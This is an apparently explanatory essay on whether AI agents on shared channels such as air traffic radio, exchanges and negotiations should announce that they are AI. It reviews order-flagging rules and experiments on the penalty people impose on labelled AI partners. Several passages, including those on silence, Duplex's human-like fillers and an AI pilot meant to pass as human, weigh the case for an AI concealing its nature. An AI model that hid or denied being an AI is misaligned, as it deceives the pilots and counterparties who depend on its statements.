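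Eurex's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* explains what the flag contains on Eurex, a large German derivatives exchange. One field identifies the person or algorithm that decided to make the trade, and another identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry it out. Suppose an algorithm decides that a firm should sell bond futures on its own account, and a human trader then chooses when and how to place the order. The first field holds the algorithm's ID and the code 22, for an algorithm. The second holds a short code for the trader and the code 24, for a person. If the firm is acting for a client, a third field identifies the client.

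With separate fields, nobody has to label a whole order "human" or "AI". This would have helped on the Rhode Island test flight, where Merlin's software handled the radio and the test pilot approved the turn. ESMA, the European markets regulator, also looks closely at who decided what. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic even when a person must approve each order, as long as a computer set something such as the order's price or timing. A program that only suggests a trade to a person doesn't count if that person carries it out.

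The flag has several readers:

- **Market surveillance staff and regulators** use it to trace suspicious or disorderly trading. Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014) explains that one trader used to be directly responsible for a trade, whereas knowledge of an algorithm may be spread across a firm's staff.
- **The exchange's own computers** act on related markings. Since April 2021, Eurex has required an extra marking on certain orders a firm places on its own account when the same algorithm made both decisions. The system uses it to stop those orders from trading with each other.
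- **The trading firm** needs to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind an order so that it can withdraw the order if something goes wrong, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

All of these readers can use the information. The counterparty usually has less use for it, because someone who accepts an offer to sell 100 contracts at a stated price gets the same contracts whether a person or an algorithm made the offer.

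The comparison with radio is weaker here, because a pilot who hears another aircraft agree to stop before a runway relies on what that speaker will do next, and may need to know whether that speaker is likely to make a mistake. Trading by chat is closer to radio, because each side has to interpret the other's messages. European law makes a similar distinction. ESMA notes that the AI Act's duty to inform people may apply to trading systems intended to interact with them directly.

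The trading model is therefore a good reason to keep the operator and software version in a record that investigators can read, but a weaker reason to tell people on a radio channel nothing.

Flagging also takes more work than it might seem. Germany introduced its own flags in April 2014, before the European rules took effect. That year, an official from Hesse, the state that supervises Eurex, admitted that regulators had "underestimated the difficulties" and that the quality of surveillance had suffered, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*.

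### Long lists and short words

The main practical objection to capability labels is their length. "Heavy" is one word, and an aircraft's weight category doesn't change with a software update. An AI pilot might be unable to see other traffic, follow hand signals or understand slang, and the next version might fix two of these problems and introduce another. The full list would take too long to read out on a busy frequency. "AI" stays accurate after every update, and it may be the only label short enough to use.

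The German flags had a similar problem. Eurex told firms to use a new flag whenever a change to an algorithm's instructions made it behave differently. In one of its examples, an algorithm had five instructions that could run in different combinations and orders, each of which might need its own flag. Five instructions can in principle form 325 sequences.

Exchanges deal with this by putting a short ID on the order and the details in a register. Under Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026), from 9 November 2026 a firm that registers a new algorithm or a substantial update must confirm that the algorithm has passed testing and state where it was tested. ESMA defines a substantial update as any change that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules, such as retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can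 add up to a large, untested change, which could easily happen to an AI speaker that its operator updates every few weeks.

Controllers already use a record in a similar way. When a British pilot says "heavy" on first contact, it is so that the controller can confirm that the aircraft matches the flight progress strip, which holds the main details of the flight. An AI pilot's limitations could go into the flight plan, with one word on the radio to remind the controller to check them. But ICAO has pointed out that flight plans have little room for unusual information. Other pilots on the frequency also don't have the strip, so they would hear only the one word.

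An AI speaker also doesn't need to list every limitation in advance. Pilots already say "unable" when they can't follow an instruction, and normally give a reason. An AI that cannot see other traffic could wait until a controller asked it to follow another aircraft and then answer "unable, no visual". This works well when there is time for another instruction. But the AI should state in its first call any limitation that matters only in emergencies, such as a slow response to "turn immediately", because by the time the controller discovered it, the aircraft might already be too close to another.

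### An AI that is good at routine calls

The hardest case is probably an AI pilot that handles ordinary taxi, take-off and landing instructions better than most people but does badly with anything unusual. If an aircraft has broken down on a taxiway, for example, the controller might say, "Go left around the stopped Cessna, then wait by the second fire truck." The AI might read this back perfectly but stop by the first truck.

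No list of limitations would have included that instruction. The label "AI pilot" might have made the controller more careful, but the controller wouldn't have known what to be careful about. The controller could slow down every call, which would waste time on the routine ones, or stop paying attention to the label after fifty correct readbacks. "Standard instructions only" would be more useful, because a controller who heard it could break the route into ordinary taxi instructions, send a vehicle to lead the aircraft, or ask the operator to put a human on the radio.

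The radio prefix "Student" shows that a single word can convey a pilot's capability. Nobody can list everything a student pilot might get wrong, but controllers have a fair idea of what students find difficult, and the CAA expects them to allow for it in the pace and complexity of their instructions. Students normally drop the prefix after first contact, but they can use it again if they feel a controller is asking them to do something unfamiliar.

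An AI could repeat its label in the same way, but only if it noticed that the instruction was unfamiliar. The language model that wrongly answered "Roger" in the simulated San Francisco flight gave no sign of noticing a problem. A system with the same weakness would leave out the label on the calls that needed it. It would be safer for the operator to choose the label after testing and have the AI use it from the first call.

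"AI" could eventually work like "Student" if regulators reserved it for systems with similar limitations and trained controllers to allow for them. At the moment it could describe both Autoland, which cannot take spoken instructions, and Merlin's software, which can answer a controller, even though controllers would need to respond to the two differently. Controllers who got used to simplifying instructions for the AI pilots of 2026 might also keep doing so long after the systems had stopped needing it. An operator could drop a capability statement such as "standard instructions only" once a new version had passed the relevant tests.

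A capability label is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and outsiders would need some way to check it. Operators can warn listeners only about weaknesses they know of, so if testing has missed one, the label "AI" may be the only warning a controller gets.

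## The case for silence where an announcement costs performance

Supporters of announcements and of capability labels both assume that better-informed listeners will act more safely. That may be wrong if people respond less well to a competent machine once they know what it is. Suppose an AI dispatcher at an airport says "Truck 1, stop", and the driver, who knows it is an AI, takes a second to wonder whether it has made a mistake. If the instruction was correct, the delay endangers the driver, whom the announcement was meant to protect.

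A label penalty here means the loss a speaker suffers because others believe it is an AI. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that bots won more cooperation than human players in a repeated game, but only from people who believed the bots were human. The penalty does not appear everywhere. In the group game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behavior predicted people's cooperation, but the AI label did not.

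When people comply less with a speaker because it is labelled as an AI, safety also doesn't always suffer, since following an AI helps only when the AI is right. Suppose an AI dispatcher gives 1,000 urgent instructions, 990 of them correct, and announcing that it is an AI makes drivers hesitate over 20 of the correct instructions but helps them catch 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Silence is safer if a wrong instruction only stops a truck unnecessarily, but if it sends a truck onto a runway in use, the 5 catches could easily matter more than the 20 hesitations. The case for silence is therefore strongest when the speaker is well tested and listeners should do the same thing whoever is talking.

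Some measures may reduce the penalty without hiding that the agent is an AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference. Incentives may work better. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners that people assumed to be machines. Regulators can already punish pilots who disobey a controller, and could do the same to those who disobey an AI's instructions.

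### Agreeing in advance

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that even when a bot works better by passing as human, the people who deal with it must decide whether it may do so, since anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. Those people might accept concealment if they knew that openness made the interaction worse and cared enough about the result. But nobody can ask them at the time, because the question would reveal that the bot is a machine. A community would therefore have to agree beforehand on a policy that lets machines deceive its members in some circumstances. The researchers leave open whether such a policy could be ethical or socially acceptable.

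Medical research offers a precedent in "authorized deception", which *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* describes as telling people before they volunteer that researchers may mislead them about parts of the study. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests naming the one matter on which deception may occur and promising honesty about everything else. A tower could similarly tell everyone on its frequency that some stations may be AI systems that will not announce it, but that no station will misstate its position, intentions or capabilities.

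A volunteer can refuse to join a study, but a pilot who needs to land can't realistically refuse to talk to the tower. Pilots' and controllers' unions could agree on behalf of their members, but not on behalf of a visiting fire officer or the passengers. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, responding to the experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), wanted a right to know at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm, which includes every shared safety-critical channel. A supporter of silence could reply that the announcement itself may cause the harm, but would need evidence from the channel in question. In the EU, agreement among users might not be enough, because Article 50(1) has no exception for better performance.

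Asking for consent in advance may also bring back some of the suspicion that silence is supposed to avoid. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* warns that people who have agreed to some deception will try to guess where it lies. Pilots would probably try to guess which voices are AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A frequency with some AI speakers is also a mixture, so an announced AI might well be trusted less there. Under a policy of silence, however, any human who sounds like an AI might also be trusted less.

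### Blind auditions

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare their proposed policy to blind orchestra auditions, in which juries choose not to know whom they are hearing. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes how the musician plays behind a heavy cloth or a room divider, sometimes after walking in on a carpet that muffles footsteps. Jurors write their ratings next to a number, and only the orchestra's personnel manager can match numbers to names. The jury learns the names after the last blind round, and final rounds are rarely blind.

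Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that blind auditions reduced discrimination. Goldin and Rouse are more cautious, estimating that blind auditions explain about a third of the increase in women's share of new hires, but some of their estimates have large standard errors and one effect persistently goes the other way. The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) reports that critics have since attacked Goldin and Rouse's study.

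Even if the audition screen works as well as its supporters believe, the comparison with radio is flawed. Jurors can see the screen, so they know the player's identity is hidden. A pilot who hears a fluent voice will usually assume it belongs to a person, and an AI agent that stays silent about what it is leaves that false belief in place.

Jurors also judge a performance they have already heard, and the player's sex is irrelevant to how it sounded. Pilots rely on what a speaker will do next, and knowing whether the speaker is an AI may help them predict it, especially if nobody has stated its limitations. Even in music, some people think the screen hides too much. New Music USA's *Eyes Wide Shut* objects that orchestras hire players without interviews or references, as if sound were all that mattered.

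Orchestras used screens in auditions both to treat women fairly and to hire better players. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that nobody owes fairness to a machine. That leaves better performance as the only reason for a machine to hide its identity, and pursuing it may conflict with respect for the people the machine misleads.

A closer equivalent on the radio would be to tell everyone that some voices may be AI, keep a list of which ones are, and open the list after an incident. Eurex's flags on trading orders already work somewhat like this. But jurors can wait until the end of the round for the names, while a pilot has to decide straight away whether to act on a message.

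### An AI pilot that blends in

In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced an AI pilot that they hoped would behave indistinguishably from a human one (General Aviation News, *Researchers develop AI pilot that can navigate crowded airspace*, 2022). One of them, Jean Oh, said, "We believe we could eventually pass the Turing Test". The system used six cameras to detect nearby aircraft, and it could understand radio messages and reply by voice. The team trained it on traffic patterns, images and radio transmissions from two airports in the Pittsburgh area. At the time, they had tested it only in simulators, with a person flying a second simulated aircraft in the same airspace.

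Their stated reason was compatibility. Sebastian Scherer, another member of the team, expected unmanned aircraft to have to adapt to existing airspace, not the other way round. This is a good reason for an AI to fly a normal approach and use standard phrases, but not to conceal what it is, since an aircraft can fly and speak that way with "Unmanned" in its call sign. In 2025 Scherer presented a later system, ViSafe, as an early step towards using AI in safety-critical settings (Lindahl, 2025). ViSafe uses cameras to help aircraft avoid one another, so it doesn't raise the question of passing as human on the radio.

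### How much airtime silence saves

Staying silent also keeps the frequency free for other people. The table gives illustrative figures for a busy channel, again allowing half a second for the word "AI".

| When AI speakers say "AI" | Times per hour | Airtime used | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every transmission | 200 | 100 seconds | 2.8% |
| On first contact only | 40 | 20 seconds | 0.6% |

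An extra 2.8% of airtime could matter on a frequency where pilots already talk over one another. An extra 0.6%, or about 20 seconds an hour, is much harder to object to. Silence could use even more airtime than that if it led people to ask whether a station is an AI. If each question and answer takes four seconds, five exchanges an hour would use the same 20 seconds.

In an emergency, the delay to a single message matters more than the hourly total. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 36 metres in the half second it takes to say "AI", so an AI shouldn't say it before "go around". But a rule could exempt urgent messages and still require the announcement on first contact.

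A one-word announcement may not reduce trust much either. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers gave similar trust ratings whether an article had a one-line disclosure of AI use or none, but a detailed disclosure lowered their trust. They checked sources least when there was no disclosure. Reading the news is very different from landing an aircraft, but if pilots behave similarly, a short announcement might make them check a little more without making them much less willing to cooperate.

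### Silence and denial

An AI speaker that never mentions what it is leaves listeners to draw their own conclusion, which is different from telling them falsely that it is human. Discussions of concealment often treat the two as the same. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues write about machines that "passively let people think" they are human, but in their experiment they gave about half of the participants false information about their partner. In a commentary on the experiment, *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, Rovatsos (2019) asks whether AI systems should ever be allowed to conceal their nature "and lie to us".

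The experiment therefore measured what a bot gains when people hear something false about it, and a bot that says nothing may gain less. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in small groups by text chat, many of them with undisclosed AI teammates. When asked afterwards, participants judged the AI teammates to be human 52% of the time and AI 32% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. Being asked may have caused some of that suspicion, but the result suggests that a silent AI would avoid only part of the label penalty.

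A policy can consistently let AI agents go unannounced and still forbid them to deny being AI. A pilot who hasn't heard an announcement can ask, but asking only helps if the answer will be true. Denial also gives listeners a reason to doubt everything else the speaker says, including "traffic in sight". A ban on denial would rarely reduce performance, because most listeners will never ask. Those who do may have a good reason, such as a strange reply to their last call.

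Some design choices fall between silence and lying. Google's Duplex, an assistant that booked restaurants by phone, said "um" and "ah". Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine wouldn't ordinarily do this except to trick people into thinking it was human. A policy that allowed silence could still ban such features and invented stories about years of flying experience.

Silence is hard to maintain on a shared channel if the AI answers questions truthfully. When one pilot asks "Are you an AI?", everyone on the frequency hears the reply. The AI could decline to answer, but if human controllers always say "no", declining amounts to saying "yes". To keep the secret, human controllers would have to decline too, which would do little to reassure a worried pilot.

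### If people discover a hidden AI

Someone will probably discover eventually that a voice they took for human was an AI. Pilots might then trust every voice on the frequency less, a loss of trust like the one Dennett warned counterfeit people could cause.

People who hide something do seem to fare worse when they are discovered than when they disclose it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. People who admitted using AI for tasks such as grading lost trust, but they lost more when someone else exposed them. If exposure on a radio channel lost twice as much trust as an announcement, for example, silence would lose less trust on average only while the chance of exposure was below one half. For an AI that talks to hundreds of pilots a day, the chance might not stay that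 low for long. But these experiments were about people who used AI, and the loss of trust was in the person exposed, not in everyone nearby.

Some evidence suggests that distrust of one AI spreads to others. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive to manipulate them. By the time the researchers revealed the incentive, trust in AI in general had fallen, including among those who had received no earlier warning. However, the agent hid its motive, and the participants knew it was an AI.

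Evidence that distrust spreads to humans is weaker. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a study by Hohenstein and colleagues in which people trusted a human correspondent less if they suspected that person of using AI to write messages. In *PeerPen* (2026), people interviewed about an AI writing tool for online mental health support expected readers to start doubting comments that humans had written without AI. The interviews could not test this prediction.

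Yan and colleagues found that participants judged their human teammates to be AI 28% of the time, even though nobody had exposed an AI. That was nearly as often as they correctly identified the AIs. Fast replies and scripted-sounding messages made them suspicious. Good radio discipline calls for both, so the most professional human controllers might attract the most suspicion.

Suspicion also takes attention. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts who were unsure whether a person or an AI had written a research summary started looking for robotic phrasing instead of judging the science. Disclosure raised their trust. A pilot trying to work out whether the controller is human may likewise miss part of the clearance.

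None of these studies exposed a hidden AI on a shared channel and then measured whether people still followed instructions from the humans on it, so the size of the risk is a guess. It probably also depends on whether the other AI speakers identify themselves. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the rest more believable, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Similarly, if most AI speakers announced themselves, the silent few would be easier to mistake for humans, and the discovery of one could do more damage.

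## Does an AI label reduce cooperation and fair dealing?

The case against AI agents identifying themselves depends on people treating labelled agents worse, and by enough to matter. Most of the evidence comes from games in which people can earn money by cooperating with, cheating or haggling with a partner. People in these games often treat a partner worse when they believe it is an AI. But some experiments found no such penalty, and in one the penalty reversed once people had seen how the AIs behaved.

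### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points used in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30 each | Player 0, partner 37 |
| **Player defects** | Player 37, partner 0 | 17 each |

Defecting always earns more in a single round, but two players who both defect get 17 points each instead of the 30 they would get by both cooperating. Playing repeatedly gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose a player's partner will cooperate until the player defects, and will then defect for good. Defecting gains the player 7 points now but loses 13 in every later round. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the player can expect four more, for an average loss of 52 points. A player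 who expects cooperation in return therefore does better by cooperating, and an AI label may change that expectation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot, without any chat. The researchers misled roughly half of each group about which kind of partner they had, which let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

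People cooperated about ten percentage points less with partners they believed to be bots. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done so far. The gap lasted until the end of the 50 rounds, even though the bots won cooperation slightly more often than humans did (46% of rounds against 41%). Advising another 190 people to treat the bot as a human did not help.

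The penalty may partly sustain itself. The bot's algorithm started with the payoff from mutual cooperation as its target. When people defected, it lowered that target, which made it less likely to keep trying to cooperate. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot.

A wider review of 162 studies, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), also found that people behaved less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards other people. But all the studies were of pairs, whereas a radio frequency or a market has more than two parties.

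### Three players and twelve points

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three. Each round, they had up to two minutes to agree how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal by settling on the same split for ten seconds, and a player outside the deal got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and steadily lost value, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. Groups stayed together for ten rounds and could communicate only by proposing and accepting splits.

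The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. Players didn't know their own labels, so any difference in earnings between the two groups had to come from how others treated them.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players had the human label as when only one did. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

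Players labelled AI earned less than players labelled human mostly because they got worse terms. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When they were included, they earned £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996. If they had joined deals as often as players labelled human but still earned £0.873 per deal, they would have averaged about £0.77 a round, which closes less than a third of the earnings gap.

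The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI, who didn't know they had that label, similarly offered more to the "human". Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled AI earned less.

An earlier experiment by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues used the same bargaining structure and found that women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of deals. Counting who takes part in deals would reveal much of that problem but miss most of the AI penalty.

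The 18% gap is mostly a transfer from one player to another. Groups in which everyone had the AI label earned £0.768 per player, only about 5% less than the £0.805 in all-human groups. In mixed groups, what the "AI" players lost went largely to the "humans". In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator cuts the pair's total from 60 points to 37. An operator would dislike either outcome, but only a reduced total leaves the people on a channel worse off as a group, so a transfer is a weak reason to keep them uninformed.

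### Naming the person behind the AI

People might deal more fairly with an AI if they knew a person would bear the loss. If so, adding the operator's or client's name to an announcement could reduce the penalty without hiding anything.

Godazgar and colleagues tested a version of this by telling some groups that the AI players were autonomous agents and others that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 a round with autonomous agents and £0.148 with delegates. This is little evidence that the delegate description helped, but the estimates are compatible with anything from shrinking the gap by about 8 pence to widening it by about 7.

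The penalty also appeared when both the AI and the person it acted for were real. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other participant, who still received the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated when a human made the partner's decision and 49% when ChatGPT did. In a trust game, the share who trusted their partner fell from 74% to 62%. Letting people tailor ChatGPT to their own preferences, such as selfishness or altruism, did not reverse these declines.

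Participants made one choice for a human decision-maker and another for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. A pilot hears one station at a time and never has to make that comparison.

Other experiments suggest that people do behave differently towards a machine when a person receives its earnings than when nobody does. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that their 1,198 participants showed more concern for a machine partner's payoff, and returned favours more, when they knew a person would receive the money. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

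*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) found that the benefit depends on who is making the offer. In the study, 78 participants in Osaka took turns with another person or GPT-5.4 to propose how to split 100 points. Both sides lost money if they took longer to agree.

| Partner | Average opening offer to the partner | Acceptance of the partner's unequal opening offers |
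|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.7 points | 85% |
| AI playing for nobody | 38.2 points | 86% |
| AI whose earnings might go to a person | 38.3 points | 98% |

Having a human beneficiary made people more willing to accept the AI's offers, but no more generous in their own offers. The sample is small, with 26 people in each row. The researchers also told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, leaving them to infer that another person might receive the AI's earnings.

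On this evidence, a supplier who reads "I am an AI negotiating for Northern Freight" may accept an offer more readily than one who reads only "I am an AI". It is much less clear that the supplier would offer the AI the same terms as Northern Freight's human buyer. The European Commission already expects an AI agent to disclose whom it is acting for, so firms in the EU may soon see the effect of this disclosure.

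### Talking first

None of the experiments described so far let the players discuss what they would do. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play the prisoner's dilemma in the table above against GPT-5.2, which the instructions described as an AI chatbot. Without a chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat of up to three minutes before the first round, and to only 85% with a chat before every round. Another 54 people played one another, with a chat before every round, and cooperated 76% of the time.

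The AI's 8.4-point lead over human partners was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games, but there was no sign of a penalty for the AI.

The chats seem to have worked because the AI did what it said it would. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the human had defected first 99.6% of the time. People were exploiting a cooperative partner, and a short agreement in chat stopped most of them from doing so.

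This doesn't prove that talking removes the label penalty. The study had no human pairs playing without chat, so it could not measure how large the penalty was to begin with. It also had nobody play GPT-5.2 believing it was human. If, for example, the AI's steadiness raised cooperation by 18 percentage points and its label lowered it by 10, people would still cooperate with it 8 points more than with a human.

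Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, come closer to separating the effect of an agent's conduct from that of its AI label. In their experiment, 1,152 people exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. Some partners were AI agents that, depending on their persona, tried to help their partner, look after themselves, or balance the two.

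Only the balanced agents won as much cooperation as human partners. The helpful agents always kept their promises, and many people took advantage of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment without revealing what the partners were, the main results were the same, which suggests that how the agents played mattered more than the label. But people broke promises to all three kinds of agent more often than to humans.

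The balanced agents sometimes broke promises too, and humans cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. An AI pilot should not copy this behavior, because it has to stop before the runway every time it promises to. A reliable AI may need some other protection from exploitation, such as the penalties that aviation authorities can already impose on pilots.

Even simple communication can help people and machines cooperate. *Cooperating with machines* describes an algorithm, older than today's chatbots, that could exchange signals with its partner and cooperated about as well as people do with each other. Anwar and Georgalos report that its pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation. This is encouraging for radio, where both people and machines are supposed to use a limited set of standard phrases.

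### Choosing between rival partners

When an AI agent has rivals, the label can hurt it more at first, because people can deal with somebody else. But the label also helps people learn which kind of partner is better.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could keep them or hand them to one of two candidates. If handed over, the points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

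In the first study, the bots were much better partners, returning 19.1 points on average while humans in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots also wrote messages more than twice as long, so an attentive selector could have told them apart. Yet when the researchers hid the candidates' identities, selectors chose bots 41% of the time and humans 45%. They attributed the humans' low returns to bots and the bots' high returns to humans. Selectors made the most profitable choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in groups without bots.

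In the second study, some groups saw an icon showing which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups favored humans, choosing them 53% of the time and bots 36%. By the second half of the game, they were choosing bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. When a third study extended the game from 10 rounds to 18, selectors who couldn't see the icons increasingly kept their money instead of choosing a candidate.

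This weakens the case for leaving AI agents unlabelled, because the missing label protected the bots from an initial bias but also stopped people from learning whom to trust. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who were unsure whether they faced a human or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards humans. But people played each game only once, and the harm from not knowing may not appear until they have time to learn.

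The penalty may also have faded in Jiang and colleagues' study but not in Godazgar and colleagues' because participants had different things to learn. The GPT-4o bots in the first study were more generous than people, so the icon became a sign of a good partner. The "AI" players in the second study's bargaining game were ordinary people, so ten rounds with them gave participants no reason to prefer the label.

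Real AI speakers will probably be more varied. If three companies operate AI pilots on a frequency and one of them is unreliable, listeners will learn little about the other two from the word "AI". They would learn faster from the operator's name because they could connect each good or bad experience with the company responsible.

### When nobody can see who did what

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* reports almost no label penalty. Groups of three people and one simple bot played ten rounds. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and could put any number into a common fund. The researchers increased the fund by half and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole.

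The bot was labeled as a human for some of the 236 participants and as an AI for others. Average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five. Participants mostly repeated their earlier contributions and adjusted to what the rest of the group had given.

However, participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had contributed. Whether the bot gave everything or nothing made no significant difference to how much people contributed, so it isn't surprising that they didn't respond to its label either.

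Participants also couldn't treat the AI differently, because giving it less meant giving the two other humans less as well. A controller can delay one aircraft and a trader can offer one firm a worse price, so this experiment is weak evidence that labels would be harmless on either channel.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments on the features that seem to matter most.

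| Experiment | Could players talk? | Could they choose or exclude partners? | Could they see what a partner did? | Was there a real AI or bot? | Result for the labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | No | No | Yes | In about half the games | About ten points less cooperation |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Only through offers | Yes | Yes | No | About 18% lower earnings |
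| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes, in most groups | No | Yes | Yes | No less cooperation than a human, with chat |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but a new partner each round | Yes | Depended on the persona |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but partners changed | Yes | Chosen less at first, more later |
| *Bounded Normative Equivalence* | No | No | No | Yes, a simple bot | No detectable difference |

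Communication is probably the most important of these. The clearest penalties come from games without conversation. Among the experiments in the table that showed people what their partner did, an openly labelled AI matched or beat humans only where the players could talk. But the experiments with conversation also used real language models, which usually cooperated, so the models' behaviour may partly explain the result.

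An experiment that changes only the label isolates the reaction to the word "AI", but the partner still behaves like a person. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models and found that the two groups made similar total gains from trade but used different strategies. People who bargain with a real model may adjust to its strategy as well as its label.

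### Trading and negotiation

On an exchange like Eurex, the other side of a trade doesn't see the flag on an algorithm's order, so it can't penalise the algorithm. A labelled AI that negotiates by chat is easier to penalise. If a firm's AI asks three carriers to quote for the same delivery route, and they can see that it is an AI, they can make it a worse opening offer than they would make a human, or spend their effort on another customer. This case combines the flexible terms studied by Godazgar and colleagues with the rival partners studied by Jiang and colleagues. A penalty is plausible in the first few deals, but would probably shrink if the AI proved to be a reliable customer that paid on time.

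The 18% figure is a poor guide to what the firm would lose. The players in that experiment had equal power and couldn't talk, whereas a supplier negotiating with Walmart's chatbot may be anxious to keep an enormous customer. An AI may also bargain well enough to make up for its label. Fu and colleagues describe a supply-chain experiment by Chen and Huang in which people bargained with language models playing suppliers. The results mostly resembled those between humans, but the AI suppliers got higher prices in one condition, where the human retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and could only exchange structured offers.

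If a firm loses money because its negotiator is openly an AI, most of that money goes to the other party. The firm can decide whether automation saves enough to justify the loss, and can use a human negotiator if it doesn't.

### Why air traffic control may be different

A controller and a pilot both want the aircraft to land safely. Neither gains by deceiving the other about which runway to use, so the incentive to defect that defines the prisoner's dilemma is largely missing.

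Part of the label penalty seems to come from people caring less about machines rather than expecting less of them. Anwar and Georgalos cite research by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The selectors studied by Jiang and colleagues avoided bots in the first two rounds even though they didn't expect lower returns from them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes this as an unequal obligation, in which people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return. This part of the penalty may matter less on safety-critical channels, because a pilot who feels no obligation to an AI controller would still want to avoid a collision.

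But a shared aim may not remove the penalty completely. Two of the games in Dvorak and colleagues' study gave players little or no reason to cheat. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they join a risky hunt together, but a player who joins alone does worse than one who plays safe. About 76% joined when a human made the partner's decision and 70% when ChatGPT did. In the coordination game, where players needed to match choices, the share choosing the most popular option fell from 69% with a human to 60% with ChatGPT. Across the five games, people who found the AI's decisions harder to predict suffered larger losses.

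These results are more relevant to aviation than those from the prisoner's dilemma, because a pilot constantly has to predict what others will do. But players in such games must guess their partner's plan, whereas on the radio the controller states the plan and the pilot reads it back. That exchange may remove most of the uncertainty, as one chat did for the people playing with GPT-5.2.

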